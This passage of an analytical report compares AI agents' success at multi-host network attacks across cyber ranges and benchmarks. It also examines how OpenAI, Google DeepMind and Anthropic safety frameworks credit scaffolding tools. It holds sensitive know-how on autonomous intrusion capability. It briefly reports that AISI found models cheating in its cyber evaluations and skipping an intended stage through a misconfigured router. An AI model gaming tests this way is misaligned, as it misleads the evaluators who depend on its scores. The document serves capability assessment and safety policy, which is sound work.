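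Sonnet 4.5 therefore improved on both skills. It looked in the right place and wrote an exploit for the Struts flaw, which Sonnet 4 had tried and failed to do in one of Singer and colleagues' runs. Anthropic describes the exploit in one passage as built from scratch and in another as a reproduction of an existing one. The flaw has been public since 2017 and is famous because of the Equifax breach, so the model's training data very likely contained descriptions of it. Memory probably helped Sonnet 4.5 both to choose the attack, once it had recognised the application, and to write the exploit. It might plan and execute much less well against a flaw it had never read about.

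Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. Without Incalmo, it made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 networks Anthropic tested. The older Sonnet 4 had taken a critical asset from 3 of Singer and colleagues' 40 networks at the command line, but the sets of networks differ and "meaningful progress" is a looser standard than theft. Anthropic describes a successful attack in detail but not the three failed trials or the five networks where the model got stuck. Logs from those failures would be more useful for identifying which weakness remained.

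### Five agents with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Deng and colleagues ran the same five attack agents with different models, keeping the rest of each agent unchanged. Most of the agents' developers had models of GPT-4o's generation in mind. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025.

| Agent | XBOW tasks completed | Practice machines taken, of 13 | GOAD hosts taken, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% → 42% | 5 → 7 | 0 → 1 |
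| AutoPT | 28% → 40% | 4 → 7 | 0 → 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% → 49% | 6 → 7 | 0 → 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% → 45% | 6 → 8 | 0 → 1 |
| Cochise | 34% → 43% | 4 → 4 | 1 → 2 |

On the short XBOW tasks, GPT-5 raised scores by an average of 11 points. The weakest agent with GPT-5 did slightly better than the strongest with GPT-4o, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent.

No agent took more than two GOAD hosts with either model, which Deng and colleagues interpret as a sign that better models do little for planning. The table doesn't support this well, because every agent gained a host. Their combined total rose from 1 to 6 out of 25, a larger proportional increase than on XBOW. With only five hosts, an agent's improvement would not show up unless it took at least one more host.

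Compromising the first host may also require a different mix of skills from compromising later ones. When Deng and colleagues tested the older agents with more recent models, the agents gained an initial foothold on GOAD but then failed to move through the network. If the GPT-5 runs went the same way, the newer model helped agents enter the network more than it helped them move through it. Both steps require a suitable attack and a working command, but moving through the network also requires a record of which credentials work where.

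The paper also reports that the five agent designs performed more alike as the model improved, with the gaps shrinking by over half. On XBOW, the best agent's lead over the worst fell from 12 points to 9. As a share of the worst agent's score, the lead fell from 44% to 23%, a drop of just under half. On the practice machines, the reported GPT-5 range of 7 to 8 leaves out Cochise, which stayed at 4. With Cochise included, the gap between the best and worst agents grew from two machines to four. The data therefore give only limited support to the idea that newer models make the surrounding software less important.

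### Reasoning on and off

GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in too many ways to show what reasoning contributes. Deng and colleagues have a cleaner test, in which they ran the same model with its reasoning mode off and then on. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each in five agents: their own PentestGPT v2 and all of the earlier ones except Cochise. That makes 15 comparisons, and these are the combined results:

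| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW tasks, average | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| Practice machines, of 195 | 112 | 130 | 22% |
| GOAD hosts, of 75 | 22 | 29 | 13% |

Reasoning produced similar gains on all three benchmarks, about 7 percentage points on XBOW and 9 on each of the other two. If it had mainly improved planning, the gain should have been largest on the long attacks on GOAD, and if it had mainly improved execution, on the short tasks on XBOW. Reasoning seems to have helped a little with both skills, or with something that both require, such as reading command output correctly.

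The XBOW result is fairly secure. All 15 scores rose, usually by 6 to 10 points, while repeated trials of the same setup varied by 2 or 3. (Deng and colleagues give 6 to 10 points as the range for every setup, but PentestGPT v2 gained only 3 with Gemini.) The GOAD result is less certain. With reasoning on, the agent took one more host in 7 of the 15 comparisons and the same number in the other 8, and one host is the smallest possible difference. If gains and losses were equally likely, all seven changes would be gains 1 time in 128. But the 15 comparisons share one network and three models, so they are not independent, and that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

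Four of the agents also ran with GPT-4o, which makes it possible to see how much of the progress since 2024 required the reasoning mode:

| Test, four agents combined | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW tasks, average | 32% | 47% | 55% |
| Practice machines, of 52 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| GOAD hosts, of 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

About two-thirds of the improvement on XBOW and the practice machines came with reasoning switched off, as did five of the six hosts on GOAD. Extended reasoning during the attack therefore accounts for the smaller part of these agents' progress.

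Reasoning training may account for more of the gain than these results suggest. Switching off the reasoning mode stops the model from working through the problem at length, but it doesn't undo what the model learned in training. Reinforcement learning on hard problems may have made GPT-5.2 better at choosing and writing commands even when it answers directly, in which case some of the gain in the middle column also comes from reasoning training. The reasoning mode also uses more computing power for each decision. An agent with reasoning off might have closed part of the gap if it had used the same amount of computing power on extra attempts.

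The surrounding software made a bigger difference than whether reasoning was on. With reasoning off, PentestGPT v2 completed at least 76% of the XBOW tasks with every model, while no older agent completed more than 61% even with reasoning on.

### The Last Ones

The newest models in Deng and colleagues' study date from late 2025. For 2026, the best series of results comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models on its own cyber ranges. AISI describes these as expert-built networks with hosts, services and flaws arranged in a chain that starts where the attacker first has access. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete.

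In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

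The rise from 3 to 6 is less impressive than it looks. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. A real doubling could also come from a small change in skill. Suppose that a model has the same probability $p$ of getting past each of the 32 steps. Its chance of finishing is $s = p^{32}$, so

$$p = s^{1/32}$$

A success rate of 30% implies that the model gets past 96.3% of steps, and a rate of 60% implies 98.4%. Slightly better commands or slightly better choices would be enough to explain the difference, and counting complete attacks can't distinguish between the two.

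The three complete runs account for 96 steps, so if the average of 22 steps covers the same ten attempts, the seven failed runs completed an average of about 18 steps. With a constant 96.3% chance of success at each step, the failed runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. The model therefore completed the early steps more reliably than a constant rate implies and failed later, probably because some of the later steps were much harder than the rest.

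AISI's other results also suggest that an attack's difficulty depends on more than its length. Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, has only 7 steps, yet no model had solved it when GPT-5.5 first completed The Last Ones, which has 32. The newer version of Mythos then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on The Last Ones. If long-range planning were the main obstacle, the shorter attack should have been easier, although AISI may divide the two attacks into steps of different sizes. It seems more likely that individual steps in Cooling Tower required knowledge or techniques that the models lacked.

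Besides the ranges, AISI has a set of 95 narrow tasks that test separate skills, such as working out how a program functions without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a website. These tasks require much less planning across machines. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the results for the hardest group:

| Model | Expert-level narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
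|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | Finished 2 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | Had not finished it |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | Had not finished it |

The two models with the best scores on separate skills were also the only two that had finished the network attack. Better execution could explain both results, since an agent that gets stuck less often gets further. A general improvement in both execution and planning could also explain them. AISI leans towards the second explanation. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees growing skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of broader progress in autonomy and programming.

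Neither range had active defenders or penalized models for actions that would have set off an alarm. A newer model could therefore finish by trying more actions for longer, without choosing them any better. Undefended ranges may thus exaggerate how much planning has improved, as Rigaki and colleagues' tests with a simulated defender also suggest.

### Zero Energy

AISI made its next range, Zero Energy, harder by leaving out the planted route. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps and described it publicly on 1 December 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected every model released in 2026 to fail on the range.

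Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with three separate Active Directory systems, for the corporate, management and research divisions. The network has a dedicated computer for administrators, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs software that blocks suspicious programs. The model started from a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no account on it. It had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research division's main administrator account, and AISI gave it nothing but that objective.

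Three OpenAI models tried, all from the second half of 2026 and all with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the difference from Sol is far too large to be due to chance if Sol had a similar number of attempts.

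According to AISI, the two Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI says no model had behaved like this on its earlier ranges.

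These results are hard to divide between planning and execution. An attacker using known techniques chooses a task and then performs it, but an attacker who has to invent the technique does both at once, because each experiment tests whether the task is possible. A model would fail if it couldn't choose sensible experiments or couldn't write the code for them, so the Astra models must have been good enough at both. They also kept usable records over runs that often lasted more than 15 hours, though their scaffold may have helped with this.

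Sol's failures are harder to interpret. It had solved most of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, so the length of the attack alone probably doesn't explain the failures. Sol may have lacked the ability to find new flaws. In a later comparison described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unreported flaws in real products, including some in widely used software, that Sol had not identified. On a network without a planted weakness, the ability to find new flaws may matter more than skill in ordering familiar steps.

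A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services, including the servers that manage accounts, without first taking over the outer hosts. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says that the models in effect started from a position of assumed compromise, although they still had no login details. This is an important flaw for a study of multi-host attacks because it removed some of the moves between machines that make planning and state tracking difficult. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since Sol presumably attacked the same network. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

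The network also had no security team to detect and respond to the attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Some of these differences make a real company harder to attack than Zero Energy, but others make it easier, since neglected systems are often the simplest way in.

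### Whether planning failures depend on the model

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues claimed that agents fail at planning and state tracking because they cannot judge difficulty, and that this inability is largely independent of the model. They expect better models to fix limited context, poor instruction-following, unreliable tool use and gaps in knowledge, but to still have trouble planning across ten or more steps, deciding when to stop exploring, and keeping track of findings.

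Some evidence supports Deng and colleagues' claim that execution depends on the model and planning doesn't. In the runs that Li and colleagues labelled, planning errors were about equally common with Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, while code failures were twice as common with DeepSeek. Deng and colleagues' own evidence is less direct, because their main results give a single set of failure percentages for all four models the agents used. Separate failure counts for GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have tested the claim much better than the totals on GOAD do.

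The two models in Li and colleagues' comparison also come from the same period. Over a longer interval, planning appears to change with the model. Sonnet 3.5 gave up without scanning the network, while Sonnet 4.5 went straight to the server that mattered. Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack of which Opus 4.6 had completed half on average. In every completed run, the Astra models crossed a network for which nobody had written a plan, which seems unlikely if their planning had stayed at the level of 2025.

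Deng and colleagues also named three kinds of problem that they did not expect better tools or prompts to solve:

- attacks that require a new technique, where an agent finds no documentation to follow;
- networks whose defenders set traps, such as a fake service that looks vulnerable;
- campaigns that last for weeks, in which the attacker has to connect findings from separate sessions.

Zero Energy is strong evidence that the first is not a lasting limit, because the models had to invent techniques and did so repeatedly. It provides no evidence about the second, because nobody was defending the network. It provides only slight evidence about the third, because a 43-hour run is much longer than most earlier tests but far shorter than several weeks. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that future models might solve problems they had classed as hard.

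A narrower version of their claim may still be true. Agents in 2026 could still judge difficulty poorly, with larger budgets hiding the weakness. A model that spends 30 hours on dead ends and 10 on the right attack gets full marks on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time and for less than half the money. It might have abandoned bad ideas sooner, but it might also have generated text faster, needed fewer tries to get its code working, or cost less per token. To tell these explanations apart, AISI would have to count the lines of attack that each model started and dropped.

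### Changes that arrived with reasoning training

Reasoning training became common at about the same time as several other improvements, and most comparisons between model generations don't separate their effects. Each of those other improvements could have reduced planning or execution failures without reasoning training.

Better programming is the most obvious alternative explanation for newer models' apparent gains in planning. An agent that writes reliable code has fewer failed commands to investigate, and it makes better decisions because its results are more trustworthy. Like an attacker with a tested exploit, it can also sensibly give up after fewer failures, which may look like better judgement. None of the comparisons between generations can rule out that better code accounts for part of the apparent improvement in planning.

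Newer models also know more. Sonnet 4.5's attack on the Equifax copy depended on remembering a particular flaw, and such knowledge shortens the search for a way in. Zero Energy is a better test of reasoning because AISI had planted no known weakness for the models to remember. The models also had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look up a solution.

Longer context windows could reduce how much information models lose. The average record from the command-line agents on MHBench would fill 42% of a 128,000-token window, the size of GPT-4o's, but only 5% of a million-token window. Deng and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall just below 42%. If accuracy depends on the share of the window in use and not on the number of tokens, a model with a larger window would lose fewer passwords even if it reasoned no better. Sinha and colleagues' adding task did not involve an attack,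 but it is still the clearest evidence that reasoning itself protects a model from the effects of a record full of errors.

Larger budgets may have mattered most on Zero Energy. Singer and colleagues stopped each trial on MHBench after 75 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so under that limit it would have scored zero, the same as Sol. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, while Li and colleagues stopped their agents at 20 million. The fastest run cost about $50. If its average cost per token matched the median run's, it used about 22 million tokens, and the 20-million-token limit would have stopped it just before it succeeded.

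AISI has found that such limits distort comparisons over time. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress. If newer models make better use of a large budget, a low limit will hide the advantage, and a high one will show a sudden leap between generations. AISI accepts that the problem may affect Sol in particular, which might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

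Cheating also complicates these comparisons. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test has shown some skill, but possibly not the skill that the researchers meant to measure. Cheating can also be hard to distinguish from a legitimate attack, as with the router on Zero Energy. Forging connections through it was a legitimate attack on the simulated network, and a real attacker would have used the same opening, but it let the models skip the stage that AISI had built to test how they would get inside.

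## How safety assessments credit the tools given to a model

AISI gave the Astra models little more than a Kali Linux machine and a goal when it tested them on Zero Energy. Singer and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 far more help through Incalmo, and the model broke into 37 of their 40 networks. The best agent using the same model at a command line broke into 3. A company deciding what safeguards such a model needs would draw very different conclusions from these two results.

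Let $v(M,T)$ be the success rate of a model $M$ with a set of specialised tools $T$. Let $G$ be general-purpose tools, such as those in Kali Linux, and let $\varnothing$ mean that there is no model. An assessor could then credit the model in at least three ways:

- the combined-system rule uses $v(M,T)$, the score with the specialised tools;
- the general-tools rule uses $v(M,G)$, the score with ordinary tools only;
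- the uplift rule uses $v(M,T)-v(\varnothing,T)$, the gain over the same tools without the model.

### Crediting the combined system

The main argument for the combined-system rule is that attackers choose their own tools, so an assessor who leaves the tools out is testing the model under a restriction that no attacker has to accept. The GTG-1002 group built its own connection between Claude and open-source tools. By July 2026, about 18 months after the first version of Singer and colleagues' paper, anyone could download ARTEX, which makes a similar connection. ARTEX may be weaker than Incalmo, but an assessor who dismissed Incalmo in early 2025 as something only a research team would build would have relied on a barrier that soon weakened.

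A combined score can also give early warning. Sonnet 3.5 needed Incalmo to steal data from the Equifax copy, and by January 2026 Sonnet 4.5 could do it from a command line. This is only one network, with a famous flaw, but it suggests that a model's results with help are a reasonable guess at what its successors will do on their own.

However, the score may reflect the tools more than the model. Anthropic cautions that "some tooling in Incalmo was built specifically with these research scenarios in mind". To avoid this, separate teams could build the tools and the networks, with no contact until the test.

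The rule also sets no limit on how much of the attack the tool may do. If a program could carry out a whole attack by itself, any model able to start it would get a perfect score. Incalmo does far less than that, but with it, all ten models that Singer and colleagues compared succeeded on 6 to 9 of 10 networks. A regulator who went by those scores would treat GPT-4o mini as nearly as dangerous as Sonnet 4. That might be correct if Incalmo worked equally well on real networks, but then restricting Sonnet 4 would do little good, because an attacker could use GPT-4o mini.

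### Crediting only general-purpose tools

A developer controls its model but not the tools that other people build around it, so it makes sense to test what the model can do with general-purpose tools. Giving every model the same tools also makes the scores easier to compare. A strong enough model doesn't need much help. The Astra models made or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, so a test with general-purpose tools could still reveal how dangerous they were.

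For a weaker model, the same test can badly understate the risk, as the difference between 3 and 37 networks shows. It is also hard to say which tools are general-purpose. Kali Linux includes Metasploit, so an agent at its command line has a large collection of ready-made exploits. ARTEX became public during 2026. If assessors count whatever is publicly available, a model's score can rise with no change to the model, but if they use a fixed list, the test falls further each year behind the tools real attackers use.

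Internet access makes this even harder. A connected agent might find a suitable framework, install it and work out the settings, and the model would deserve the credit for all of that. If an assessor installs the framework in advance, the test can't show whether the model could have done this itself. Cutting the connection, as AISI did on Zero Energy, prevents the agent from doing it at all. But if the connection stays on, the agent may find a published solution to the test.

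### Crediting the uplift

People were breaking into networks with Metasploit long before anyone connected it to a language model. The uplift rule therefore counts only what a model adds. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of how much AI helps human attackers, recommends this kind of measurement. It advises researchers to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks, and it advises regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models provide.

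A test of "the same tools without the model" still needs someone or something to operate the tools. A simple program, a novice and a professional would get different results. Compared with a professional using the same tools, a model might not raise the success rate but could still save days of work, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to attack thousands of companies.

Danger can also be high when uplift is low. If a simple program with Incalmo could break into 35 of the 40 networks, a model could add at most 5, but those 35 would still be vulnerable. And Incalmo might not exist without language models, since Singer and colleagues built it for them to use. Counting it as part of the baseline leaves out the models' role in making such tools worth building.

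The baseline rises if it includes other developers' models. AISI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading ones by 4 to 6 months, according to a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre quoted by Help Net Security. Each new model would add only a little compared with models released a few months earlier. Every developer could then truthfully report a small uplift while the total danger grew quickly. Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this problem.

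### Three verdicts on one experiment

The main comparison on MHBench shows how far apart the rules can be:

| Rule | Calculation for Sonnet 4 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | Networks entered with Incalmo | 37 of 40 | It can break into almost any of these networks |
| General tools | Networks entered from a command line | 3 of 40 | It can rarely break in |
| Uplift | Networks entered with Incalmo, minus those that Incalmo could enter without a model | 37 minus an unknown number | Anything from almost no effect to a very large one |

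Sonnet 4 entered 37 networks with Incalmo and 3 without it, so Incalmo added 34. Under the uplift rule, the model's uplift is instead the number of networks Sonnet 4 added to what Incalmo could enter without a model. Singer and colleagues didn't run Incalmo without a model, so that number is unknown. If a simple program that tried the five actions on every host could enter 5 networks, the model's uplift would be 32, but if the program could enter 30, the uplift would be 7. Caldera's result can't be used as a substitute, because Caldera had different actions.

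Rigaki and colleagues ran such a baseline in their simulated network, using a program that chose its actions at random. On the smaller network without a defender, GPT-4 won every run, an uplift of 45 points over the random program. GPT-3.5 won about a third of its runs. A combined score would credit it with those wins, but the uplift rule gives it about −22 points because an attacker would have done better with the random program.

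The definition of success matters as well. If the attacker needs every critical asset, even the combined-system score falls to 9 of 40.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, draws on more than one of these rules. Its testing instructions follow the combined-system rule. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, using a version that rarely refuses and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in real use.

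A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it has stayed below one. Someone still has to decide whether a model lacks a capability, and the framework allows OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group to conclude that it does if the model stays below preset levels on the automated tests. That conclusion can be wrong if the scaffold in the test is too weak to bring out the capability. A score is also a lower bound only if nobody fitted the tools to the test. Incalmo's 37 of 40 could easily be higher than the same system would score on unfamiliar networks.

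For cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can do so by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The first route needs both planning and execution, while the second needs much less planning across a network. A model that was very bad at moving between hosts could therefore still reach High if it was very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

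There are also two ways to reach the higher level, Critical. "A tool-augmented model" qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute" new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. Only the first criterion mentions tools, but this probably makes little difference because OpenAI's instructions call for the best scaffolds in every test.

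Neither of OpenAI's cyber levels states a baseline without AI, whereas the High level for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity only earlier, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. It tracks a risk only if attackers couldn't already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI. After that, a model can cross the cyber thresholds without anyone calculating how much it adds to what attackers could already do.

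In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI says its High capability level includes models that "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". A model could therefore also qualify by helping human attackers, even if they made most of the plans.

Under OpenAI's framework, a new tool can trigger a new assessment. The framework covers agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant new features for existing models. It can't apply as directly to software that outside developers build around a model, although OpenAI says it watches for new techniques and reassesses when necessary.

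In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, Astra. That is about the strongest claim that a lower bound short of the threshold can support. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and that much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity stayed paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the 2025 wording may change.

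### Google DeepMind's measure of cost

The clearest statement of the uplift rule comes from Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the resources an attack requires. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which keeps some attacks out of most people's reach. A model that did the work in a day would let more people carry out such attacks, even if it did nothing an expert couldn't.

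Their method has four steps. They selected seven common types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, and chose tests for those stages. The last step is to run the tests and estimate how much the model reduces the time, effort or expertise each stage takes. The baseline for time is how long the task takes with "human, non-AI tools".

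Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. They report success rates rather than savings, so the results look more like scores under the general-tools rule. The model could run shell commands one at a time and had 30 turns per challenge. That limit is tight, given that Claude Code needed 26 steps just to break into one old messaging program in Wang and colleagues' tests. Rodriguez and colleagues took the good precaution of using both their own scaffold and one from the company that wrote the challenges, but they report a single set of scores, so readers can't see how much the choice of scaffold mattered.

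The model failed at execution, inventing parameters and using wrong settings, and at planning, falling back on generic strategies or repeatedly trying small variations of something that hadn't worked. It did best, at 40%, on challenges about avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues suggest depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. If so, software that wrote the commands might have raised the other scores considerably. The researchers mention Incalmo as an example of a more complex scaffold but did not use it in these tests.

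### Anthropic's policy and AISI's caveats

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards across the industry. An earlier version let Anthropic deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under any such policy, the measured distance depends on the tools the model is given in the test. If the threshold were "can break into most company networks", Sonnet 4 would look far from it when given only a command line and uncomfortably close when given Incalmo.

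Anthropic has used both approaches in its research publications. Its summary of the Incalmo work lists better tools as one of three ways the danger could grow, alongside larger models and models trained specifically for hacking. Its January 2026 test of Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax copy used only standard tools.

AISI tends to test a model with ordinary tools and then warn that it might do better with more help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models succeeded "without human help". According to Help Net Security, AISI believes that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

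AISI's other work supports the warning about scaffolding. According to the trade association techUK, AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better access to tools "consistently improves performance" on its cyber tests. The evidence on human steering is weaker. When AISI used AI to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. But the exercise was defensive, and part of that effort went into building an automated test rather than guiding the model.

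The Zero Energy results are therefore a lower bound on what the models could do in that network, but not on how often they would succeed against real companies. According to Mathur, AISI says a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

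### What this means for separate scores

An assessor could avoid some of these problems by scoring planning and execution separately, but the scores are easy to misread. Take two invented models that each succeed in 3% of attacks. As before, an attack needs both a correct plan and working commands, and the two are independent. The aids in the last two columns raise one skill to 90%:

| | Correct plan | Working commands | Success without help | With an execution tool | With a planning aid |
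|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planner | 60% | 5% | 3% | 54% | 4.5% |
| Strong coder | 5% | 60% | 3% | 4.5% | 54% |

The strong planner's 5% for execution is reassuring only as long as nobody can get the tool. It is not very reassuring for well-known flaws, because many have public exploits, but it is more reassuring for undiscovered flaws, since no library can contain exploits for them.

The strong coder's low planning score is reassuring about only some attackers. A novice may be unable to supply the missing plan, but an experienced criminal can. Software such as CheckMate's planner and Incalmo's attack-graph service can also do part of the planning. An assessor who relies on a low planning score should therefore say which attackers and planning software they have in mind.

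Averaging a model's planning and execution scores hides differences in risk, both with and without tools. A model that scores 90% for planning and 10% for execution has the same average as one that scores 50% for both. Without help, the first succeeds in 9% of attacks and the second in 25%, so the second is more dangerous today. With perfect execution tools, the first would succeed in 90% and the second in 50%, so the first could become more dangerous.

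Google DeepMind's results are a real example of this problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30% of those about writing malicious software, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The average is 22%, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a particular attacker. One who had to exploit a flaw to get in would first need the skill the model is worst at, and its ability to avoid detection would be of little use until they were inside. One with a stolen password might not need to exploit a flaw at all.

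If an attack needs both skills, multiplying their scores is a better guide than averaging them, as long as the skills are roughly independent. If either skill is enough, as with the two routes to OpenAI's High level, the higher score matters most.

The split also goes out of date when a new model replaces the old one. Suppose the strong planner's successor makes a correct plan 70% of the time and writes working commands 80% of the time. It succeeds in 56% of attacks without help and 63% with the same execution tool. The tool added 51 points for the old model but adds only 7 for the new one, whose weaker skill is planning. A developer who relied on the old measurement might put a lot of effort into keeping exploit libraries from the new model, even though they would add little to its success rate.

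An old scaffold can hide a new model's progress, too. A menu of five actions helped the models of 2025, but it might limit a newer model that could devise other actions. Scaffolds also suit some models better than others, as Wang and colleagues found when they ran Claude Code's scaffold with o4-mini. So assessors need to repeat the tests on each new generation of models, both with and without the aids. Haigh similarly advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

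### What an assessment should disclose

Readers can apply whichever crediting rule suits their purpose if an assessment tells them enough about the test. It should state:

- who chose each step, including choices that people made before the run began, and any hints they gave the model, such as what Rigaki and colleagues told GPT-4 about the size of the network;
- who kept the record of hosts, credentials and failures, and whether the model had to extract it from raw output or received a tidy list;
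- who wrote the commands, and whether the model had to fill in any details, as it did with the 19 small actions on MHBench;
- how much of the network the exploit library covered, and whether the people who wrote the library had seen the network first;
- whether the tools are public and, if they aren't, roughly how much work it would take to build them;
- the budget for each run in time, tokens and commands, along with the number of attempts. Help Net Security quotes an AISI estimate of how fast models were improving that specifies a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times as many;
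- how many minutes people spent steering the agent or checking its claims, and what they decided;
- the results with each aid removed in turn, with all of them removed, and with the tools run by a simple program instead of a model.
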